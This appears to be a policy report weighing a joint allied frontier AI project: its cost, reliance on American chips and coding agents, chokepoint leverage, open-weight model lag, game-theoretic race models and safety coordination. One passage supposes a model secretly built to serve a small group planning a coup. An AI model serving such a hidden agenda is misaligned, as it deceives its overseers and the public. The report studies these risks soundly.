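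Leicht's estimate of staff costs may be too high. He wants about 150 senior researchers at $5–8 million a year each. Even at $8 million each, they would cost less than $5 billion over four years, about half of what he budgets for them. The $40 billion he budgets for the other 3,000 technical staff works out at more than $3 million per person per year. He thinks the project would have to pay this well because it couldn't offer shares in a company about to go public. It would also try to recruit from the leading labs, whose staff know methods that the labs don't publish.

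Leicht suspects that, if all went well, the project could deploy a frontier model within about two years of launch. It would produce a first, rudimentary model, a few months behind the frontier, within months of the first data centres opening. In an interview with Reed (2026) a week after the cutoff, Leicht said he expected the price to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay. On these estimates, the project would already cost about $600 billion, and a launch in January 2027 could produce a frontier model in early 2029.

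### How the estimate compares with current spending

Brookings expects capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle to exceed $700 billion in 2026, more than five times Leicht's yearly figure. Leicht calls such comparisons misleading because those companies need enough computing power to serve billions of people. Anthropic is a better comparison, and it has had to publish its commitments because it plans to go public.

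*Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company's amended filing of 10 November lists $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, mostly for computing. About $71 billion is due in the 12 months after September 2026, and the company projects $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, an average of about $106 billion a year. By comparison, Leicht's figures for chips, data centres, temporary computing and power total about $80 billion a year.

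So one American lab has already committed about a third more per year than Leicht budgeted for matching one. Some of its computing will serve paying customers, so his figure might still be enough for research and training. But the amount to match is rising quickly. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gave a much lower figure from the original filing two weeks earlier, although the two totals may not cover the same things.

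An allied project would also find it hard to copy how Anthropic pays for data centres. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) shows that the company spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. Other companies build the data centres, and Anthropic's promise to pay helps them borrow the money. An allied project with no customers could make a similar promise only if governments backed it. If the project rented from American cloud companies instead, the US government could order them to close its account.

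The EU's planned gigafactories are far too small for Leicht's project. Seven sites with the minimum of 100,000 chips each would more than double the EU's current AI computing power, but would hold less than a quarter of the chips he wants. The EU programme budgets about $49,000 per chip, including the data centre, while Leicht allows nearly $100,000. His figure includes a premium for inexperienced builders buying in a tight market. At the EU's cost per chip, his chips and data centres would cost about $147 billion and the whole project about $350 billion.

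Even an effort focused on industrial AI would be hard to finance. Brookings estimates that a credible one by middle powers would need several hundred billion dollars, while the most plausible European and national funding could provide tens of billions. It suggests a joint European bond. The EU has the economic capacity to borrow, but joint borrowing for a new purpose would probably face a legal challenge. The EU is also due to begin repaying its pandemic debt in 2028.

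### Two things the project would need from America

An allied project would first need enough chips. Leicht told Reed that not even 3 million Blackwell-class chips are currently for sale, so the project would have to outbid existing customers or buy out their contracts. Nvidia might welcome the project because it likes having many different buyers. Nvidia also has much more influence with the Trump administration than Anthropic does, and could argue against restrictions.

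The US government would have an obvious reason to refuse. In June it feared that someone would get past Fable 5's safeguards, and an allied project would create a similar model outside its control. Washington might even treat its allies worse than China. Leicht explains that some American officials want to keep selling chips to China so that Chinese companies have less reason to develop their own, but this reason doesn't apply to allies, which aren't close to replacing Nvidia.

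The risk of the United States blocking chip sales would grow as the project succeeded. At first, American officials might let the sales continue because they didn't take the project seriously. Once it had a good model, intelligence agencies would have more reason to ask for a ban. By then governments might have spent $200 billion or more, with half the chips still undelivered. Washington doesn't automatically exempt its friends from chip controls. Its November 2026 rule imposed licence requirements on Thailand, an American treaty ally.

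The project would also depend on American *coding agents*, AI systems that write and run software with little supervision. Leicht expects most workers at a frontier lab in 2027 to be AI agents, with humans mainly supplying ideas. A researcher who moved from San Francisco to Paris and lost access to the agents would work much more slowly. Meanwhile, American labs would keep improving their agents and using them for research, so the gap would widen.

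Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for developing rival frontier models. Leicht hopes OpenAI might sell the project a large contract, or that the project could offer to run American agents in its own data centres. The project would then use those agents to build its own as quickly as possible.

This second dependency has become less serious since he wrote. In November, Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so anyone with enough compute can now run it privately. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that it performed about as well as two leading American models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, in Moonshot's own tests. An allied lab that lost its American agents could use Kimi until it had something better. Security officials might object to using a Chinese model in a strategic project, and the leading labs may have better unreleased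 agents. These problems would slow the work, but they are less serious than a chip ban, which could stop it.

### Could lithography and memory protect the project?

Leicht's answer to a chip ban is what he calls a *coercion shield*. If Washington stopped chip sales to the project, the coalition would withhold things that American AI needs, including raw materials and the Dutch company ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. If South Korea joined, the coalition would also withhold memory chips.

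He thinks this threat is more promising than the usual talk of exploiting ASML's position because the whole coalition would back it and it would put pressure on both the US government and Nvidia, which couldn't produce its chips without these supplies. The demand is also modest, because Washington would only have to keep allowing sales that Nvidia wants to make.

Leicht thinks the likely founding members are the EU, Canada and Australia, and that South Korea, Japan and Britain are unlikely to join reliably because they depend on American security guarantees. Without South Korea, the coalition would lose probably its quickest way to hurt Nvidia, which is to withhold the memory chips that every new AI chip needs.

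A ban on new lithography machines would do damage more slowly, because factories would keep the machines they already have and would mainly be unable to expand. ASML could do damage sooner by refusing spare parts and repairs. But many of the affected factories are in Taiwan and South Korea and make the chips that the project itself wants to buy, so carrying out the threat would cut the coalition's own supply.

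Brookings, which opposes such threats, notes that American export rules already cover some chipmaking equipment made abroad with American technology. Washington could therefore respond by restricting the equipment makers. Leicht told Reed that it could also retaliate in unrelated areas by imposing tariffs, ending intelligence cooperation or weakening its support for European security. He admits that no clever AI policy would solve this.

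The United States could also try to split the coalition, for example by offering Britain large data-centre investments and a broad exemption from export controls if it stayed out. Leicht proposes that members commit most of their money and other resources at the start, with no way to recover them if they leave. That might hold the group together, but it would also make governments more reluctant to join.

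A coalition that uses its chokepoints to protect its own project has less to bargain with elsewhere. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that middle powers instead use their leverage to help the United States compete with China and ask for continued access to frontier AI in return. Winter-Levy and colleagues (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, conclude that chokepoints are valuable in almost every future they consider. A government therefore has good reason to protect its position in the chip supply chain whether or not it backs a joint model.

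### The more hopeful case for a joint project

Seven months before the cutoff, 29 authors, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, proposed a cheaper route in a paper published through the Paris Peace Forum. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry et al., 2025) argues that middle powers could reach the frontier by combining their computing power, researchers and data.

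An accompanying article on the OECD's AI policy site, *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, compares training a model to writing a book, and using it to printing copies. Training costs the same however many people use the model, while the cost of running it grows with use. Countries could share the cost of training, and each could then pay for the computing its own users need. This is a good argument for one joint project over several national ones, whatever the price.

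The blueprint projected that the leading training run would cost $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028. The leading computing cluster would cost $5.7 billion in 2026 and $20.6 billion in 2028. These numbers are much smaller than Leicht's mainly because they cover a single run and a single cluster, whereas Leicht counts four years of experiments, coding agents and repeated training. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that a lab may undertake several such projects a year.

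The projection now looks too low even for one cluster. Leicht reports that Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month to rent xAI's Colossus. That is $15 billion a year, more than twice the blueprint's projected purchase price for the leading cluster in 2026. Abecassis and colleagues warned that their method had significant limitations, and they cited other forecasts many times higher.

The timetable was optimistic too. Both the blueprint and the OECD article projected five European gigafactories, each with at least 100,000 chips, by 2027. The EU did not open bidding for them until July 2026.

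The third assumption was that clever design could make up for a smaller budget. The blueprint cited DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France as examples. China's progress supports the assumption, since its developers now publish models close to the American ones despite tight limits on their chips. Mistral, however, has not kept up with OpenAI or DeepSeek, according to McNeil. Leicht warns that the low costs reported for some Chinese models cover only the final training run, not the experiments that made it possible. Evidence from 2026 suggests that a well-run lab can get close to the frontier with less computing power, but nobody has yet overtaken the leaders that way.

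The blueprint's case on talent is also weaker than it sounds. It reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, but that count would include a French researcher who has spent 20 years in California and doesn't want to leave. The blueprint suggests that an inspiring project with enough computing power might bring such people home, but Leicht thinks it would also have to match American pay.

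The largest assumption in both plans is continued access to American GPUs. The blueprint concedes this dependence in a note, saying that having enough computing power "means U.S.-produced GPUs" in practice. The June order was about models, not chips, but it made that access look less safe.

### Would a model a few months behind be enough?

Leicht thinks a fast-follower model fails exactly when an ally needs it, because it can't replace the best models once Washington has cut off access to them. Supporters of the fast-follower approach reply that a slightly older model can still handle most tasks and gives American suppliers less power over their customers. Much depends on the "frontier premium", Winter-Levy and colleagues' term for the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives such as open-weight models.

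*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this gap in days. For each open-weight model, it finds the first day that a publicly available proprietary model had scored at least as high on a common index. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

These lags grow until the next release. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. There was no steady trend among earlier leaders. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025.

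Other measures mostly give a longer lag. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Public tests may overstate open models' abilities because developers can prepare for the questions.

By Raschka's figures, a user who had permanently lost access to Fable 5 on 12 June could have downloaded a model with a higher overall score on 4 November, less than five months later. Since 1 December, the user could also have chosen Ergo, which is roughly level with Fable 5 and comes from an American company.

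This counts against one of the blueprint's objections to relying on open models. Abecassis and colleagues expected security agencies to stop companies from publishing models once they became powerful enough to be dangerous. Yet less than six months after Washington cut off foreign access to Fable 5, Amazon published Ergo, a model with a similar overall score, for anyone to download. An overall score is a poor measure of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, so officials may have judged Ergo less dangerous, and they could still block a stronger model.

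For routine work, a lag of a few months matters little. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds that open and closed models can both do tasks that would take a person less than eight hours. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that businesses will use open models more and more for repetitive tasks. Open models also limit what American companies can charge, since Kimi, an open model, costs half as much to use as Claude Opus 5.5.

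Leicht's strongest reply is that having the better model could matter more for research as companies automate their testing and manufacturing. A country that always has the better model could then start each round of improvement sooner and patent the results first. He accepts that discovering a new material three months early may not matter much if the material takes two years to reach production. A lead may also compound in AI development, because a lab with better coding agents can build the next model faster. A follower using weaker agents would then fall further behind each year.

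In *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, the economist Cristina Caffarra (2026) mocks predictions that Europe will be finished within five years without frontier models. She argues that tying European industry to American labs would only let the labs capture more of it. She is right that much of Europe's industrial strength comes from data and expertise that no American lab has, but a bank can't rely on that expertise alone to defend itself against attackers with better models.

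The two sides disagree less than they seem to. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht recommends combining sovereign models below the frontier with several deals to import the best models. In his June essay, he also supports using ordinary economic policy to encourage fast-followers, partly because they weaken American leverage a little. He objects to treating fast-followers as protection against a long lockdown in which American labs release their best models only to the US government.

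An ally can't use today's lag to predict how it would fare in that lockdown, because Raschka compares open-weight models only with publicly available ones. If Anthropic had a far better model and gave it only to the American government, Kimi would still appear to be 93 days behind.

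## Would more developers mean a faster race?

*Race pressure* is the incentive to develop AI faster or less carefully for fear that a rival will get there first. An allied frontier project could add to this pressure, but only if it came close enough to worry the leading developers. Interconnects AI counts four substantive providers of closed models, whose weights stay private. More developers publish open-weight models. The best of these models, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind at the start of December, by Raschka's measure.

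If EUROPA and the other allied projects stay well behind, the frontier will still have four developers. A successful joint project would make five. Several national projects might bring the total to seven or eight, but this is very unlikely given Leicht's estimate that one would cost about $500 billion. Allies could also fund a fast-follower, which would add a developer a few months behind the frontier.

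### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams competing to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works as intended, so if the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30% chance of a disaster that hurts everyone.

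A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its *enmity* towards the rival. At full enmity (*e* = 1), a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose every developer knows the others' capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, so overtaking is worth about *s* − Δ. Staying behind is worth *s*(1 − *e*), because the leader's AI works with probability *s*. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile only if *s* is above Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses Δ/*e*, or total safety if Δ/*e* is more than 1.

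In the following example, the leader starts 0.6 ahead of the runner-up and then a newcomer may enter.

| Newcomer | Leader's safety at full enmity | Chance of disaster at full enmity | Chance of disaster if enmity is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 40% | 0% |
| 0.9 behind the leader | 0.6 | 40% | 0% |
| 0.3 behind the leader | 0.3 | 70% | 40% |
| 0.1 behind the leader | 0.1 | 90% | 80% |

In this model, newcomers behind the existing runner-up don't affect the race, however many there are, but a single newcomer ahead of the runner-up and close to the leader makes it much more dangerous. The best American labs already seem close to one another, so an allied project would probably have to become one of the top two developers before it reduced the leader's safety.

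Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but an ally may mind an American success less than China does. By the same reasoning, a newcomer 0.3 behind with enmity of only 0.5 would leave the leader's safety at 0.6, even if the runner-up had full enmity. The June order probably made such friendly competition less likely, because an ally that expects Washington to withhold the best models has more to lose from an American win than one that expects to share in the benefits.

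### Does the number of teams matter?

The number of teams matters more before anyone knows who will lead. Armstrong and colleagues assume that each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. A higher μ makes skill matter more relative to risk-taking, so the race becomes safer.

With full enmity, a maximum capability of 1 and every team's capability public, their formula gives a 67% chance of disaster for two teams, 75% for three, 80% for four and 83% for five. The gap between the two best teams tends to be smaller when there are more teams. But each added team raises the risk by less than the one before, so going from four developers to five would matter less than going from two to three.

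Adding teams can lower the chance of disaster when each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors. With enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 56% to 72% if the maximum capability is 1, but lowers it from 3% to about 1% if the maximum is 5.

Knowing more can also make the race more dangerous. It is safest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. Whether knowing everyone's capability is safer than knowing only their own depends on the enmity between teams and how much skill matters. Real developers are between these last two cases, because they publish test scores for the models they release but keep quiet about the ones they are still working on.

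### Adding luck and time

In this simple race, the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. It defines *decisiveness* as how much a small lead in performance improves a state's chance of winning. Greater decisiveness usually makes the race more dangerous, because a state that cuts corners on safety is more likely to benefit. In the extreme case with no luck, the leader's safety is again its lead divided by enmity.

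Luck makes it less certain that a distant newcomer is harmless, because a team in third place could still win and the leader might cut its safety a little in response. Luck also makes public information more useful. States compete less when they learn they are far apart, though they cut safety drastically if they learn they are close. In the main example of Emery-Xu and colleagues, public information is safer than private information until decisiveness reaches about 6, the level at which a lead of 0.1 gives a state about a 65% chance of winning.

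They also consider a race in which the loser can cause a disaster too, for example by running its own dangerous tests. Both states then take less care, because each bears the whole burden of its own caution but shares the benefit with the other. This is a reason to worry about a follower even if it never threatens the leader. An allied lab six months behind could still have an accident or let someone steal its model.

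The effect of a close race on safety also depends on how hostile the competitors are. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a lagging state that is only moderately adversarial doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise the wider result by saying that a larger gap makes a race safer when enmity is low, but more dangerous when it is high. An enemy that is far behind may be desperate enough to gamble on a risky technology, but an ally has much less reason to.

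*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) considers how fast labs develop AI when they compete for a commercial prize, as AI advances from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. In this setting, a catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them stand to gain. Slower development gives safety researchers more time to learn before each new level of capability, but it also means more months of exposure to that risk at each level.

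A lab in this model accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the danger by enough. Gan calls the required reduction a *hurdle*:

hurdle = *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

*N* is the number of labs, and *r* is the monthly rate at which they discount future gains. κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning the prize, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The hurdle rises with each added lab because every lab counts only its own share of the danger, which shrinks, and has one more rival to take the prize from.

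| Labs | Monthly hurdle | Compute spent on capability research | Time to the final stage | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Five | 12.5% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three, if being first is half as decisive | 4.5% | 8% | 29.4 months | 49% |

The probabilities follow from chosen inputs and are not forecasts. For the case with three labs, Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then chooses κ so that the labs spend half their compute on capability research. The differences between rows are more informative, but they also depend on those choices. A fifth lab makes no difference only because Gan reserves 5% of compute for safety, and four labs already spend the other 95% on research.

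These rows also assume equal labs, each with its own compute, which describes a successful joint allied project better than it describes Mistral or EUROPA. But a leader would still have good reason to take a follower seriously. With Gan's value for κ, a lab three months behind has about four-fifths of the leader's odds of winning the prize.

A follower could also slow the race, because the leader gains less from being first if customers can soon switch to a similar model. By Gan's formula, a fourth lab that made being first half as decisive would lower the hurdle from 8.3% to about 5.8%, so the four labs would develop more slowly than the original three. But customers can already switch to open-weight models, so one more follower might add little to this effect.

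### Chips, staff and open releases

An allied project would compete with the leading labs for chips and researchers. Outbidding them for chips could slow them for a year or two, but hiring their researchers could speed up the race by helping the project catch up.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study an industry with a fixed pool of resources, so a newcomer has to take resources from the others. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work.) They still find that more firms mean faster development and more danger, because each firm devotes a larger share of its resources to speed. If the industry is large enough, firms keep racing even when they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good, because a firm that dropped out would give up its chance of winning and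 still suffer from a catastrophe.

A careful newcomer could be an exception. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains that a government-sponsored project that put safety first could make private rivals more cautious. But a government that builds a model because it fears a cutoff needs the model soon, and a project on Leicht's two-year schedule would be under pressure to cut corners on safety. To relieve that pressure, governments would have to fund the project long enough to let it miss its deadlines.

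Publishing an allied model's weights might reduce or increase race pressure. Gan finds that if every lab published its discoveries immediately, they would all slow to the pace they would choose together. No lab could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger created by its own research. One allied project couldn't produce this result alone, because American and Chinese labs could use its discoveries and keep their own secret.

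Competition may also be more dangerous when developers use similar technology. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that firms are more likely to release AI too early when their technologies are closely related. An allied project that hired from American labs and used American coding agents would probably have technology similar to theirs. The German contest for new methods might produce technology that differs more. Choi and colleagues also find that firms sometimes delay a release to learn from a rival's experience, so competition doesn't always lead to earlier releases.

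### What the models leave out

Most of these models have a clear winner or a final stage, which fits the race to build the first atomic bomb better than competition over a succession of commercial products. An essay in Lawfare argues that AI competition has no finish line. It points out that competitors quickly copy each other's advances, so a leader that speeds up may help its followers too. If this is right, a lab that comes second loses less than in the models and has less reason to take risks.

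The models also leave out one government's power to restrict another's supplies. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a leader with a rival close behind can respond only by cutting its own safety. The United States could instead restrict the rival's access to chips. That might protect the American safety margin, but it would be the kind of cutoff that the allied project was meant to guard against.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that react to each other as the race goes on. When two firms can immediately see each other stop, both stop by a definite point. When they find out only after a delay, each may keep going because it can't tell whether the other has stopped, and they can race until disaster. This result is compatible with the earlier finding that information can be dangerous, because that finding concerns learning that a rival is almost as capable, which gives a lab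 a reason to hurry. Seeing that a rival has stopped gives a lab a reason to stop too.

### How leaders react to a close follower

The history of weapons suggests that fear of a follower can speed up a leader even if the follower is far behind. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. Emery-Xu and colleagues also write that the US Air Force privately believed in 1957 that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By 1961 the United States had 40 of these missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had only four. The United States still went on to have more than 1,000 by 1965.

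Those rivals were enemies, so Galileo, Europe's alternative to GPS, is a better guide to how Washington treats an ally's competing system. American officials don't seem to have hurried to improve GPS in response, since CSIS still considered its modernisation too slow in 2004. But there was also much less to gain from having the best navigation satellites first than there is from having the best AI first.

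The best-known case in AI is DeepSeek's release of R1 on 20 January 2025. According to *How far behind are open models?*, the gap between open and closed models was smallest around then. A week later OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote on X that it was "invigorating to have a new competitor" and that the company would bring some releases forward. OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January, but Altman had said on 17 January, before R1 came out, that it would be ready in about two weeks. The release date is therefore not evidence that OpenAI sped up, though Altman's post shows that he wanted to look quick to respond.

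The gap grew again after January 2025. R1 may have spurred the leading labs, they may already have been about to improve, or open developers may have slowed down. Anthropic's Dario Amodei responded to DeepSeek with an essay calling for stronger controls on chip exports to China. An ally that relies on American chips should probably worry at least as much about that reaction as about a faster race.

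There is better evidence that rivals can affect safety rules. In April 2025, OpenAI said in its revised safety framework that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to check that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Under a rule like this, a new allied lab could give OpenAI a reason to relax its safeguards by being reckless, but not by its size alone.

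Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, found a similar pattern among 338 people playing a game in pairs. In each round, players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Unsafe choices increased a player's risk of a setback after winning or tying. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference to how often people played unsafely, and neither did their general attitude to risk. Both results contradicted the researchers' predictions.

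They then looked for other patterns and found that players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. Players who fell behind also tended to take more risks than those ahead, but this result was less robust. If labs behave the same way, a late allied project might cut corners to catch up, and the leaders might copy it. But each player's risk in the game fell only on that player, while an AI disaster could hurt everyone, so real developers may have more reason for caution.

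### Should there be one Western project or several?

If more developers make a race more dangerous, merging them might make it safer. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examine this idea in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). A single project would end competition between Western companies, although its own teams might still compete. It would have more money for security and fewer systems to protect. It could also combine all the West's compute to build a larger lead over China, giving it more time to slow down later.

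If Western developers merged into one project, China could respond by merging its own projects and trying harder to steal the Western project's weights. A large government project might also be slow and bureaucratic. Even if it gained a lead, politicians who had created it to beat China might be reluctant to let it pause. Competition also has some safety benefits, because companies examine one another's systems and publish safety research to look responsible.

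Hadshar and Davidson worry most that a single project would concentrate power. It wouldn't have to sell its best systems to keep up with competitors, so everyone else would probably get worse AI. Fewer outside experts would be able to notice abuses, such as a model secretly built to serve a small group planning a coup. A government could write rules against this, but a project with enough power might ignore them. Their best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good, though they are very uncertain. They think how well projects are run matters more than how many there are.

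Their argument is about whether to merge existing developers, so it only partly supports adding another. Americans already have several companies competing to serve them and watching one another. But the US government can restrict all of those companies, as it showed in June, so having several of them gives an ally worried about American power much less protection than it might seem to. Unlike a fifth American company, an allied developer would add a centre of expertise that Washington doesn't directly control.

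An allied project would also give thieves another target. Hadshar and Davidson point out that a project becomes harder to secure as it gains staff and buildings, and Leicht's joint project would be large and spread over several countries. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) considers a single project run jointly by several governments. If the United States took part, allies could gain some control without adding a competitor, but Washington would have to give up some of its control.

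A fast-follower, meaning a developer that stays a few months behind the frontier, might give allies much of the benefit of a frontier developer at less risk. Its staff would know enough to examine American models and spot problems, and its customers would have an alternative to American models. It would also put less pressure on the leaders to speed up. But a fast-follower would be a weaker check on American power if the best models stayed secret, because its experts couldn't examine them.

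## Would more developers make safety coordination harder?

Even a careful allied lab that put no pressure on its rivals would be one more party to persuade. *Safety coordination* means agreement among developers or governments on testing, shared warnings, limits or the pace of development. It ranges from two companies telling each other about dangerous flaws to a treaty that caps the size of training runs. A handful of American companies now make the best closed models, and one government can regulate them all. With a frontier lab in an allied state, at least one more government would have to consent to any agreement, which probably matters more than the extra developer.

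### What each new developer adds

Suppose each developer has a 90% chance of accepting a proposed limit, and thieves have a 5% chance each year of stealing its weights.

| Developers | Pairs that might have to bargain | Chance that all accept the limit | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 6 | 66% | 19% |
| Five | 10 | 59% | 23% |
| Eight | 28 | 43% | 34% |

These percentages are only illustrative, and real developers don't decide independently. A company is more likely to accept a limit that its rivals have already accepted. Model thieves look for the weakest target, so the worst lab's security matters more than the average. They also gain little from stealing a model that is no better than one they can download, so a fast-follower is less of a worry than a new frontier lab.

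Securing even an established lab takes a lot of work. Anthropic recently found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Leicht's joint allied project would have to build security of the same standard from scratch.

Developers in more countries would also have to coordinate under more legal systems. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support. Competition law is an obvious obstacle, because rivals that agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel. If Congress gave American companies an exemption, a European lab that joined them would still have to satisfy EU competition law.

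A joint lab owned by several governments might also react slowly in an emergency. When American officials asked the EU in May 2026 to delay some satellite pictures by 24 hours, member states took seven weeks to agree. A joint lab could avoid this if its founding agreement let the director stop a training run without asking anyone.

### When a small group is enough

The economist Mancur Olson argued in the 1960s that small groups find it easier to provide something that benefits everyone, because each member gets a large enough share of the benefit to justify contributing. Thomas Schelling later asked how many members must show restraint together for them to gain from it even if everyone else carries on as before.

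Suppose a developer that slows down loses 3 units of business but makes every developer, including itself, 1 unit safer. A developer that slows down alone has a net loss of 2, but four that slow down together have a net gain of 1 each. A fifth developer that stays out gains 4. If it joined, its net gain would be only 2 (5 minus 3), so it prefers to stay out. The four could threaten not to slow down unless it joins, but the threat isn't very believable, because they would still gain by slowing down without it.

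Outsiders may also take customers from the members. If each outsider leaves every member another half unit worse off, the four members still gain a little with one outsider, break even with two and lose with three. On these numbers, a single allied lab wouldn't break an agreement among the current leaders, but several national labs could.

Nuclear testing gives some support to this. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in 1963 to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Britain took part in the talks because it had its own bomb. France had one too, but refused to sign and kept doing atmospheric tests until 1974. So an ally with its own capability may either join an agreement or reject it. The treaty was still worth having without France, because the Americans and Soviets had done most of the testing.

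Computing power is concentrated enough that an agreement among a few countries could cover most of it. Abecassis and colleagues put the American share at about 75%, the Chinese share at 15% and the EU's at 5%. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, reports that almost three-quarters of advanced AI computing clusters were on American soil in May 2025. An agreement between Washington and Beijing could cover about nine-tenths of the world's computing power. But several American labs share the American total, so one lab needs only a small part of the world's computing power to reach the frontier, and the remaining tenth might be enough for a frontier lab outside both countries.

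An ally's lab that stayed outside a safety agreement would have trouble hiding. The forum post *AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence* argues that so few companies make advanced chips that governments could track where the chips go. It proposes an international organisation that would keep most frontier compute in a few secure facilities. More simply, the United States could sell chips only to labs that accept the agreed limits, which would remove most of the benefit of staying outside. The ally would also still depend on American permission, which it built the lab to escape.

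The essay *America First* suggests that coordination among American labs could be enough to slow the frontier, even without China, if foreign labs' releases depend heavily on what American models have already shown to be possible. The essay presents this as speculation and proposes measuring how much of each foreign release depends on American models. If the dependence is strong, an allied fast-follower would slow down whenever the American labs did, even without an agreement. But an allied lab that could advance by itself would have to agree to slow down, as would a team from the German contest if its new method worked.

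Others think a small group shouldn't make these decisions. Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* argues, in reply to Amodei, that governance must extend beyond one democratic coalition if the risks are as large as he describes. It proposes a United Nations process on verification, and a body with the authority to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. This would give a say to countries that haven't built AI but could suffer from an AI disaster. But it would probably take years, and the US government opposes global control of AI. A few developers could start with narrower rules while the wider talks continued.

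### Amodei's waiting period

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps. Frontier companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The second step would mostly involve American companies today, but it would become an international negotiation if an ally had its own frontier lab.

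In November Amodei outlined an American law based on part of this. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explains that the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers could block a release, or even internal training. The law would also hold back a model if its safety and security had not improved along with its capabilities.

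Under the newest proposal, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. The wait is meant to address Amodei's worry about *recursive self-improvement*, in which each AI model helps to build a better one, faster and faster.

Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) considers this hopelessly short. He takes a case in which AI needs six more generations to reach a dangerous level. Waiting 14 days each time would total 12 weeks, while waiting 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months. The actual delay would be shorter in both cases, because researchers could keep working with the previous model.

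Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment and may extend them. But the difference between what Anthropic does alone and what Amodei wants the law to require suggests how much competitors matter. In *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, Constantin (2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a lab in Paris were three months behind and France had no waiting period, a single 90-day wait could, in the worst case, erase the leading American lab's whole lead. American companies would then have a strong argument for weakening the law or delaying it until France passed the same one.

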